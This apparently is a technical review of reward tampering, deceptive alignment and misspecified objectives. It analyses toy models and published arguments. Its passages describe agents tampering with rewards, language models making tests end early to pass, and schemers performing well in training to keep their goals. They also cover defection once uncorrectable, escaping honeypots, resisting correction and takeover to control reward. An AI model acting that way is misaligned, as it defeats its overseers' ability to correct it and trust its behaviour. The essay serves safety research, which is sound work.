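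"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains it. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. An agent tampers with the function's inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination.

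An agent can also exploit a badly specified reward function without altering the function or its inputs. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles can drive in circles. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and exclude it from tampering. A standard MDP doesn't represent the difference, because it depends on what the designers intended. In the MDP, a tampered state is just another state with a reward.

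### A robot and a reward button

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends cleaning. A supervisor can reward especially good work by holding down a button k steps away from the robot, which gives the robot 10 per step. The button works no matter who holds it down. The robot receives no reward while it walks, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A press is supposed to mean that the supervisor is pleased, so a robot that holds the button down itself is tampering with the input to its reward function.

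Cleaning forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Holding the button forever is worth 100 once the robot reaches it, so it is worth 100 × 0.9ᵏ to a robot that starts k steps away. That is 10.9 for k = 21 and 9.8 for k = 22, so the optimal policy is to go to the button if it is at most 21 steps away and otherwise to clean. With γ = 0.99, the robot would walk up to 229 steps to reach the button.

If the button works during training and the robot keeps trying every action in every state, the convergence theorems apply. A robot that keeps its value estimates in a table will then end up holding down any button it can reach within 21 steps. The table contains higher numbers for the steps that lead to the button, so the robot doesn't need a concept of reward to do this.

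If the button is behind a locked door throughout training, the robot never visits the states around it, so even endless training doesn't determine what the robot will do once someone leaves the door open. If the button is instead disconnected but the robot can press it during training, the robot learns that pressing it brings no reward. If the policy no longer changes after training, the robot will keep ignoring the button after someone connects it.

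If the robot trains on an unlimited number of new rooms but the door is locked in all of them, the training data don't determine whether it will hold the button down once the door is open. If the data also cover deployment, where the door is open and the button works, the optimal policy holds the button down. Evan Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes optimal behaviour in deployment too, so by that definition the robot's reward is not outer aligned.

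Unlimited capacity does not change which policy is optimal. A robot with no room to store the route can't use the button, so extra capacity may make tampering possible, but it does not increase the reward for tampering.

A robot that could reach the button may never find it. Suppose the button is 20 steps away, the robot has four possible actions, and only one of them is right at each step. A robot acting at random would complete the route about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) tries. Simulators running a million tries per second would need about 13 days on average. But if the robot picks a random action on only 3% of its steps and otherwise cleans, its chance of completing the route is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ per try, far too low to expect it to happen in any real training run.

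Exact slopes might not help. Suppose any wrong step returns the robot to its starting point, where it resumes cleaning. Setting out is then better than cleaning only if the robot would take the right action at least 98.4% of the time at each of the other 19 steps. A policy that always cleans, and would act at random if it ever set out, is therefore a local optimum. It is worth 10, while the global optimum is worth 12.2.

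A Bayes-optimal robot may not know whether the button works. With the button five steps away, the trip is worth 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59.0 if it does. If it doesn't, the robot spends five steps walking there, one pressing and five walking back, so the trip is worth 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.1. If the robot thinks the button works with probability p, it should go when

59.0p + 3.1(1 − p) > 10

which requires p to be above about 12%. With the button 20 steps away, p would have to be above 82%. The same calculation applies to ordinary training in many rooms. If the button works in a share p of them and the robot can't tell which without pressing, the optimal policy tries a button five steps away when p is above 12%.

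| Idealization | The button | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited steps with full exploration | Works during training | Holds it down if k is 21 or less |
| Unlimited steps | Locked away during training | Undetermined once the door is open |
| Unlimited data from training only | Locked away during training | Undetermined once the door is open |
| Unlimited data from training and deployment | Works in deployment | Holds it down if k is 21 or less and training finds the optimal policy |
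| Unlimited capacity | Any of these | No change by itself |
| Global optimum | Works during training | Holds it down if k is 21 or less |
| Local optimum | Works during training, k = 20 | May clean forever |
| Bayes-optimal behaviour | May or may not work, k = 5 | Tries it if the chance that it works seems to be above about 12% |

### The delusion box

The best-known theoretical arguments that advanced agents will tamper rely on something close to the last row. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box". One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on observations before the agent receives them. A reinforcement learner's observations each include a reward between 0 and 1, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1.

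Let P be the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, because the agent gets 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent gets r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

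This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, and 91% for one that expects 0.9. An agent may start below this threshold, since the calculation assumes the worst case, in which an agent that tries to use a nonexistent box loses the maximum reward. The cleaning robot sets out at 12% because it would lose only 11 steps of cleaning if the button didn't work.

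Ring and Orseau found that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain event can have the box show it that event, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can use the box to make them predictable. The reinforcement learner replaces only its reward, so unlike these two it can still see the world. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because the box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside.

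This matters when the environment can change the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to zero. An optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 on every step unless it loses its code, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements, supported by arguments less rigorous than proofs.

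They also assume that the agent has explored enough to consider a delusion box as probable as the argument requires. This can't be taken for granted. Leike and Hutter's results on AIXI show that some priors stop a Bayes-optimal agent from exploring at all.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent might come to suspect that it can tamper just from its ordinary rewards. An agent that learns its goal from observations can't tell whether the goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal represents. Everything the cleaning robot has seen is equally consistent with reward coming from pleasing the supervisor and with reward coming from a pressed button.

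Michael Cohen, who also worked on the theorem about curious agents, explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or as the number the camera reads, which he calls the proximal model. It can test them by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model.

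Once the agent believes the proximal model, it gets the most reward by permanently controlling what the camera records. Cohen thinks that requires taking over the world, because people would otherwise switch the agent off. In an article for The Decoder, he and his co-authors concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

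In the interview, he gives six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that could distinguish the models are cheap.
5. The agent's possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
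6. It is likely to beat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

The first two describe a nearly Bayes-optimal agent with enough capacity to model its own reward process. The third concerns the agent's prior. Cohen says that developers might design such an agent explicitly or "stumble through policy space" until they found one. Finding one that way also requires training to get close to a global optimum over tasks that reward this kind of reasoning.

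The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For the robot with a button five steps away, each tenfold increase in the horizon lowers the threshold for trying the button by about a factor of ten.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Chance of a working button at which the robot tries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 12% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.12% |

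At γ = 0.99, the robot leaves the button alone only if it assigns odds of more than about 80 to 1 against the button working. With a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit of length, the proximal model would have to be over 6 bits longer than the distal one. Cohen thinks a chess program would easily meet this condition, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. But an agent that works with cameras and computers already has to model them, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

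This table covers the case where nobody minds if the robot presses the button. If people switched off every robot they caught pressing it, a robot would gain very little from even a working button. Cohen therefore expects an agent to avoid small, visible acts of tampering, which is why the argument for catastrophe also depends on the last two assumptions.

### Objections to the argument

Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target, so training may not produce such an agent at all. In reply, Cohen describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what each game rewards, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

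The reply is convincing for agents that have to discover their goal while acting, but less so for a robot that has cleaned floors in every training episode, because a fixed habit of cleaning works well for it. Many deployed systems also receive no reward signal. Cohen grants that such an agent couldn't run the experiment, but expects agents that never see reward to be of limited use in some settings. He adds that a chatbot could treat a user's praise as evidence about its goal and interfere with the praise instead. If praise always accompanied good work in training, that training doesn't settle whether the chatbot would do this.

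The podcast's hosts asked whether developers could show the agent some tampered rewards and mark them as not counting. Cohen answered that the proximal model would still fit these examples with one extra clause, such as "reward is what the camera sees unless someone says it doesn't count". He said that many such complications might eventually make the distal model much simpler by comparison, and that he would like researchers to study this.

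Turner also compares training with evolution. Cohen considers evolution a slow optimizer that learns only from lives people have actually lived. A training program with a model of the world can also test policies in imagined situations, such as a world with sperm banks. For the cleaning robot, an equivalent test would be opening the locked door in simulation. This would make tampering more likely only if the simulated button gave the robot the same reward as the real one and the developers let training reinforce the result.

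One remedy is to shorten the agent's horizon. If the button were 20 steps away, a robot that adds up only its next 22 rewards would keep cleaning, because cleaning earns 22 and the button earns 20. With a horizon of 23, cleaning earns 23 and the button earns 30, so the robot goes to press it. Cohen warns that an agent rewarded for the next hour might also break the clock that ends the hour. He suggests sealing the agent and its operator in a room and ending the episode before the operator leaves, so the agent has no reason to care what happens outside afterwards.

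Another remedy is pessimism. Cohen has designed an idealized agent that judges each plan by the worst of its plausible models of the world. As long as it thinks the button might plausibly not work, it values the five-step trip at 3.1 and cleaning at 10, so it never makes the trip to find out. This agent violates the assumption that agents understand the value of information.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

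Designers can also change what the agent maximizes. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward program is on a computer five steps away, and the robot could rewrite it to give a reward of 10 on every step. A standard agent values this plan at 59. An agent that judged the plan by today's program would count only future cleaning. It would value the plan at 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 at most, because it would lose five steps of cleaning, and so it would stay where it is.

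Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step k, a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function in place at step t. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it evaluates every future state with the reward function in place at step k.

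If an agent's reward function later changes, the agent will start pursuing something else. This gives it a reason to protect its current function, even from corrections, unless it plans as if it would always keep that function.

"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the difference with a small grid world in which an agent moves objects to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The agent receives the correct reward function if it passes the user, and it can also change the function's settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

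| Design | How the agent judges a plan | What the optimal agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current function, considering later changes | By today's function, knowing that it may later follow another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | By today's function, as if it would always follow it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
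| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user to learn this, then collects diamonds |

The third design looks best here, but it also allows accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say that earlier analyses suggest Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA may take them into account. Direct learning lets an agent plan for corrections, but it depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

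The guarantee for the third design requires the reward function to depend only on the state of the world and to affect the world only through the agent's actions. For example, if other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

None of this stops the robot from holding down its button, because the current reward function already gives a reward of 10 when the button is down. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, an idea from Bill Hibbard. A robot that pressed the button itself would know that the supervisor hadn't, so the reward program could withhold the reward. However, the agent might reach a belief that the program misinterprets.

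The agent's beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

According to Everitt and colleagues, these designs can remove the incentive to tamper however capable the agent becomes. Their argument uses causal diagrams, which show how an action could affect reward. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to the reward, the agent has no incentive to influence that function. But the result is about an agent that maximizes the modified objective, while standard training reinforces whatever the grader rewarded, including behavior that got its reward by tampering. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to turn their principles into practical training methods.

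### Exploited graders in recent training

Language models can easily interfere with the reward process in programming tasks, where training programs often grade code by running tests on it. By 2025, developers had reported models that learned during training to pass tests without solving the problem, for instance by making the test program end early. This is tampering, because the grader receives a false signal that the code works. Writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect is gaming, since it doesn't interfere with the grader.

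Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign and that changing the objective typically resolves the problem. They are much less optimistic about highly capable systems that pursue a fixed objective.

Turner's exploration argument doesn't apply to a flaw in a test program that the model uses every day, because such a flaw is like a nearby button. If a model chooses randomly among four actions at each step, it will reach a button five steps away about once in 1,024 tries, or about a thousand times in a million tries. For a button 20 steps away, the chance of reaching it even once in a million tries is about one in a million.

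A capable model doesn't act at random, however. If it understood the building well enough to get each step right 90% of the time, it would reach the button 20 steps away in 12% of its attempts. So as models improve, they can reach more distant exploits through ordinary exploration. But a model that could carry out an exploit may still not try it, and successful cheating stayed very rare in o3's training.

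Once a model finds an exploit during training, its developers can see it in the training records and fix the grader. They get no warning about opportunities that exist only in deployment. Training a model against every exploit it found therefore does not determine how it will behave when it first has an opportunity to tamper with its reward.

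## Deceptive alignment: which limits favour it and which exclude it

A model might behave well in training because it expects a better opportunity later. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls it scheming. The argument for expecting it runs as follows:

1. Training gives a model some goal other than the intended one, and this goal concerns what happens after training.
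2. The model understands that developers are training it and will change it if it performs badly.
3. It therefore performs well, so as to keep its goal and its chance of acting on it.
4. It acts on the goal once nobody can correct it in time.

Suppose a company trains a model to pay invoices. An honest model aims to pay them correctly. A deceptive model aims to control as much money as possible over the coming decades, but it expects to be retrained if it steals from a test account, so it also pays correctly. If both make the same payments on all 10,000 training invoices, they have the same loss, so more passes over those invoices will not distinguish between them.

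A model can give a false answer without being deceptively aligned. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger gives the example of a language model that could write correct code but, with no ulterior motive, copies a bug that humans often write.

### Does infinite data exclude deception?

In the 2020 debate about his definition of outer alignment, Hubinger claimed that deception should never occur in the limit of infinite data, because a deceptive model "has to defect on some data point". If it defects in some situation, it gives a wrong output there and so isn't optimal on every data point, and if it never does, its hidden goal causes no damage.

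Unlimited data rules out the deceptive model only if the data includes the situation in which the model steals. Hubinger's limit meets this condition because it includes all deployment data. But if the company supplies unlimited training invoices that all involve test accounts, the honest and deceptive models still perform equally well in training.

The objective also has to account for the theft. One commenter imagined a model whose official output is always correct but whose computation hacks the machine it runs on. Hubinger answered that the definition of "output" can include such effects. That fixes the definition, but a developer who scores only the payments would still not detect the hack.

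The claim therefore describes which models count as optimal, and doesn't predict what training will produce. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger predicted that training produces deceptive models by default. He defined training there as everything that happens before the model can take a catastrophic action that feedback can't correct quickly enough. Under that definition, the catastrophic defection always falls outside the training data, even if developers keep training the model while people use it.

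### An opportunity that comes once

Suppose the model pays N invoices, and exactly one gives it a chance to take all the company's money. If the theft counts as one error, the average loss is 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. A limit that requires only the lowest average loss therefore permits the theft. Hubinger's limit forbids it, because he requires the right output on every data point.

If real opportunities to steal keep arising at a fixed rate, a model that takes them has a permanently higher average loss, so an exactly optimal model does not steal. But if the rate is one in a billion, a model that steals at every opportunity is still within a billionth of the best loss. A developer could count each theft as a million errors, but training can apply this penalty only after a theft has occurred, and cannot apply it at all if the model also disables its training.

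Developers can create fake opportunities, often called honeypots. Suppose there are n fake opportunities for every real one and the model can't tell them apart. Stealing gains it G if the opportunity is real and costs it C if it is fake. It expects to benefit only if

G/(n + 1) > nC/(n + 1), or G > nC

If a model would gain 1,000 times as much from stealing as it would lose from being caught, 1,000 fake opportunities for every real one are enough to deter it. A model that underestimates the proportion of fakes will steal from a test account, and the developers will catch it.

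But this scheme fails if the model has even one reliable sign that an opportunity is real. Hubinger expects honeypots to expose some early deceptive models, then stop working as models get better at recognizing honeypots. He also expects that retraining a model after catching it would mostly make it more cautious, since that is a smaller change than replacing its goal. In the formula, the model would raise its estimate of n.

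### What could break the tie

If honest and deceptive models have the same training loss, we need some account of what else determines which one training produces. The main arguments about this rely on different idealizations of training.

| Argument | Idealization | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A set of global optima, all equally likely | Deceptive |
| Simplicity | A Bayesian prior that favours simple models | Deceptive, if the intended goal is complex |
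| Speed | A prior that penalizes computation | Honest |
| Order of learning, or nearest goal | A path through training | Deceptive, if small steps lead there |

Hubinger uses the path idealization when path dependence is high, meaning that the route training takes affects the final model, and a prior when it is low. In both cases, he assumes what he calls the limit of adversarial training, where only a model that fully understands the developers' aims can score perfectly, because training includes enough situations designed to expose mistakes. This rules out agents like the one in CoinRun, because developers can move the coin.

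Three kinds of model could still score perfectly. An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model also finds out what the developers want and does it, but as a means to its own ends.

### The order in which a model learns

Hubinger's path argument begins with a model that follows rough proxies for the intended goal. Suppose the invoice model tries to get every invoice paid at face value. This is right 90% of the time, because some invoices are duplicates or fraudulent. The model gradually learns enough about its situation to know what the developers would want in 99% of cases, but still acts on the proxy. Training can close this gap in three ways.

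| Change to the model | Correct payments |
|---|---|
| Refine the proxy, one exception at a time | 91%, then 91.8%, then 92.4%, and so on |
| Make the model follow the company's payment manual | 95%, because parts of the manual are out of date |
| Make it care about getting invoices paid at face value for decades to come | 99% |

The last change works because it gives the model a reason to please the developers until it can act freely. The figures are invented, but they follow Hubinger's reasoning. He thinks training is unlikely to perfect the proxies before the model learns about its own training, because both kinds of learning have diminishing returns and so progress together. He compares the model after the second change to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This is usually its mother, but correcting the exceptions takes many further steps. A long-term goal needs only one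 change, after which any improvement in the model's understanding immediately improves its behaviour. Hubinger makes a partial exception for predicting text, where the intended goal may be simple enough to learn directly.

Carlsmith considers a similar argument, that turning a model into a schemer may be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve the model's score. This depends on which high-scoring goal is nearest to the model's current goal. He asks whether a series of small changes could produce a schemer if each has to improve the score.

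Suppose pleasing the developers requires a sacrifice of s by the model's own standards and brings it a benefit of F later, and the model gives the future a weight of w. It complies when wF > s. If F is 10 and every s is 1, its behaviour doesn't change until w exceeds 0.1, so gradient descent gets no signal to raise w from zero. But if some sacrifices are tiny, even a slight concern for the future changes what the model does in those cases, and training can reinforce that concern. The nearest-goal argument therefore works only if training includes sacrifices of many sizes and no non-deceptive goal is nearer.

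Carlsmith notes that before a model understands its situation, training instead penalizes a long-term goal whenever the goal leads the model to give up reward. He therefore thinks that shorter tasks, or more adversarial training before the model gains this understanding, could reduce the risk.

### Whether a deceptive goal would last

In Hubinger's account, once a model is deceptive, training no longer affects which long-term goal it has, because any such goal leads to the same behaviour. He makes an exception for regularization, which could be decisive with unlimited steps. If some weights only encoded which goal the model had, without affecting its training behaviour, weight decay would gradually erase them, just as it erased the difference between the weights in the two-weight model. The loss might preserve the model's concern for the distant future, since that keeps it performing well,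 but would not preserve the particular goal.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a schemer's goal might "float around" in this way. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to perform well, because performing well would not protect its goal. It might still comply if it expected later AI systems to share its goal, or if it valued power for AI systems in general. Carlsmith regards several such alternatives as speculative or as requiring much more specific goals. A deceptive goal could therefore survive a long training run but not an endless one.

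### Counting goals

The counting argument covers only the models that score well, regardless of the path training takes to reach them. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to perform well, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more kinds of schemer, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict version. He prefers a "hazy" version, which says there seem to be so many ways to end up with a schemer that we should give the possibility substantial weight unless something rules it out.

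Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to new pairs. A function that fits those examples can give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the other roughly 100 million pairs, so a function chosen at random from those that fit would get about 0.005% of the new problems right.

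Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to do badly on new data. These classifiers were nearly perfect on their training data but performed at chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of a normal network that got 98.5% right. Gradient descent could therefore have reached networks that fail on new data, but it consistently finds ones that do well.

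Carlsmith argues in reply that a bias against overfitting is not yet evidence of a bias against scheming, and gives an analogy. Bob lives in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that he ate out, we should think he probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he went golfing, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues gave the wrong answer about his leisure, but that tells us little about where he ate.

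His reply defends the possibility of scheming, but it doesn't support a high probability. It is natural to start with equal odds for every restaurant because restaurants are separate things that anyone can count, but goals have no such natural units. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said it provides less the further the counted space is from actual training.

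### Counting networks instead of functions

Alex Turner identified the mistake more precisely as counting functions instead of measuring how much of the space of network weights produces each one. Hubinger agreed that counting functions is wrong, but said he had always meant to count ways of implementing them.

Suppose, for example, that a model is a string of 100 random bits and its training data lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line needs 20 particular bits and ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ strings implement it. A program that memorizes the data needs 30 particular bits, plus r bits that fix its answers on other inputs. There are 2ʳ memorizing functions, and 2^(70−r) strings implement each one, so together they have 2⁷⁰ strings, whatever r is. The line is therefore about a thousand times as likely as all the memorizing functions combined.

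The number of possible goals cancels out in the same way. Let h be the number of bits needed to specify an honest model's goal, and c the number needed to give a model some long-term goal, whatever that goal is. If everything else is equal, the odds in favour of deception are

2^(h − c) to 1

In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steve Byrnes described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. He argued that "The goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, takes less space than "The goal is helpfulness". He added that c should not include the ability to plan and deceive, because anyone discussing very powerful AI already assumes that ability.

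This answers the overfitting parody, but it leaves h and c unknown. Hubinger said that researchers don't understand the space of network weights well enough to do the count effectively. Turner concluded that the argument provides almost no evidence, and he is right that it yields no number. The formula doesn't support either Carlsmith's estimate that the probability of scheming is about 25% or Belrose and Pope's estimate of perhaps 0.1% or less.

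The estimates also cover different cases. Carlsmith's figure assumes a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has trained on varied, long tasks. Belrose and Pope's figure covers scheming that arises spontaneously in future AI systems generally. Turner discussed language models with only light training on human feedback, and he explicitly excluded training meant to make a system autonomous.

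### How much simpler a deceptive goal would be

Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into a store of knowledge about the world, a method for pursuing goals, and a goal. A perfectly performing model needs the first two whether or not it is deceptive, so only the goal's complexity differs. An honest model's goal gets more complex as the developers' intentions do, while a deceptive model's goal can stay simple.

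Carlsmith finds simplicity arguments for deceptive alignment often vague about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. He thinks a deceptive model probably saves little by Hubinger's measure, the length of code needed to write down the algorithm. Like an aligned model, it needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values to behave well, so it saves only on the pointer to the concept it uses as its goal. If a model has a million concepts, pointing to any one of them takes about 20 bits, so a simpler goal saves at most about 20 bits. Under a pure simplicity prior, though, a 20-bit saving would still make deception about a million times as likely.

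Belrose and Pope doubt that a network would have a separable goal, because keeping one requires general machinery that a specialized network can do without. They also argue that a part resembling a goal need not control the whole system. For example, a hospital program might sample N surgical plans from a language model and choose the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. As N grows without limit, they expect the program to find plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than ingenious plots to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason to doubt that unlimited search turns an internal score into a goal of the whole system. The argument is less persuasive for a system trained to carry out long plans in the world, where such errors would reduce its reward.

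They add that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Carlsmith answered a related point by noting that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after its behaviour changes. The measure of simplicity determines whether this counts as a sudden change or as one consistent policy, and the argument about short programs has the same weakness.

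### The cost of extra reasoning

Deceptive models do have one disadvantage under a prior, because they must work out that doing the task serves their goal and check whether they can defect yet, while an honest model can start directly on its task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any benefit from a simpler goal. He suggests that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in a form people can read, and making real opportunities to defect harder to distinguish from traps.

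Suppose deception has a simplicity advantage of b bits, but the extra reasoning raises the average loss by g per example. If training samples from a Bayesian posterior, the odds in favour of deception after n examples are

2ᵇ · e^(−gn) to 1

If the deceptive model has a simplicity advantage of b = 20 bits and a cost of g = 0.000001 per example, the honest model becomes more likely after about 14 million examples. Hubinger says it matters greatly whether the advantage of deception is 10 bits or 10,000, but at the same cost per example, even 10,000 bits would be outweighed after about 7 billion examples. Unlimited training data therefore favour honesty for any fixed cost above zero, even if the data contain no opportunity to defect. If the cost is exactly zero, the simplicity advantage remains no matter how much data is added.

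Capacity may determine which case applies. A small model that spends computation on scheming has less left for its task, but a large enough model may be able to do both without losing accuracy. If data go to infinity at a fixed model size, the posterior favours the model that doesn't scheme, because it is more accurate. If capacity goes to infinity first and removes that difference in accuracy, the posterior favours the simpler model. The formula also assumes that gradient descent samples from such a posterior, which nobody has established for large models.

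Hubinger thinks a direct preference for fast models would make AI systems uncompetitive. His evidence is double descent, in which the smallest model able to fit the training data does worst on new data. But the number of parameters measures storage as well as computation, so this is weak evidence about speed. He suggests that a penalty on the average amount of reasoning per input might do better, but he expects it to prevent deception only on easy inputs. On inputs that need long reasoning anyway, deception could still be the easiest strategy.

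### Evidence about which tie-breaker operates

Recent experiments offer some support for parts of the path account. o3 mentioned more and more often that it might be in an alignment test, even before any safety training. This fits Hubinger's expectation that models learn about their training before they acquire exactly the intended goal, although here the developer chose the order of the training stages.

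o3 increasingly follows its grader, which we would also expect if training were connecting a model's actions to its understanding of what the developers reward. But we can't tell from this trend whether a model is deceptive or a reward-seeker.

*Training Natural Schemers* found that traits planted in a model still affected its behaviour after reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which suggests some path dependence. To test whether the training path or the prior determines the result, researchers could give several copies of a model different motives and put them all through the same long training. If the copies ended up alike, the common result would show what the prior favours. If each copy kept its original motive, developers would have to prevent deceptive goals from forming early, because later training would not remove them.

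## Misspecified objectives and power-seeking: arguments that start from an optimal policy

We can ask what the best possible policy for an objective would do even when we can't predict which of several equally good models training will find. Researchers have used this approach to argue that a slightly wrong objective leads to very bad results, and that capable agents will seek power whatever their objective is.

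### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes that people care about, such as a video site's advertising revenue and the well-being of its users. People's utility rises with every attribute, but the AI system's proxy objective depends on only some of them. The attributes share a limited resource budget, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The system changes the world step by step until it has maximized the proxy.

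Their example of a recommendation system has four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Let a be revenue and w be well-being. Utility is a + w, and the limits on users' time and attention require a² + w² ≤ 100. The site starts with a chronological ranking, where a is 1 and w is about 9.95. The system's objective rewards only revenue, and the system uses all the available time and attention, so a² + w² = 100.

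| Revenue | Well-being | Utility | Well-being lost per extra unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 | 0.6 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.1 |
| 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – |

At first, optimization helps, because each added unit of revenue reduces well-being by less than one unit. Once revenue passes 7.07, further optimization does harm, and by 9.95 the whole gain is gone. A system within 0.5% of the highest possible revenue therefore leaves people no better off than before, even though it does exactly what the objective rewards and tampers with nothing.

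The size of the harm depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. If well-being stops at zero, utility ends only slightly below where it started. If well-being can instead go negative, and each further unit given up frees one unit of the budget, the constraint becomes a² + w ≤ 100. A revenue of 12 then requires a well-being of −44, and a revenue of 20 requires −300, which gives a utility of −280.

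Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. If a continuous proxy rises with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, optimizing it fully pushes utility below any given level, provided two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every utility level, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be bounded. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. It fails if the budget is a + w ≤ 10, because each extra unit of revenue then reduces well-being by exactly one unit, and full optimization leaves utility at 10.

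This argument depends on a search that gets close to the global optimum and a range of actions wide enough to trade well-being for revenue, but not on unlimited data. More data about what raises revenue would not add the missing attribute to the objective, and by Evan Hubinger's definition the objective is not outer aligned however much data the system has. Data would help only if it led people to change the objective.

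Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the objective or switch the system off at regular intervals. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, people can reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of budget, then change the objective or stop the system. In the example, they would reward revenue until it reached 7.07. If the system might waste resources, it could give up a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue in its first step, so only switching it off immediately avoids any risk of loss. Both responses assume that the system lets people change its objective or switch it off.

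### Small errors and the information needed to avoid them

An objective can take everything into account and still go wrong. Van Roy (2025) gives an example with three states in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, then a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

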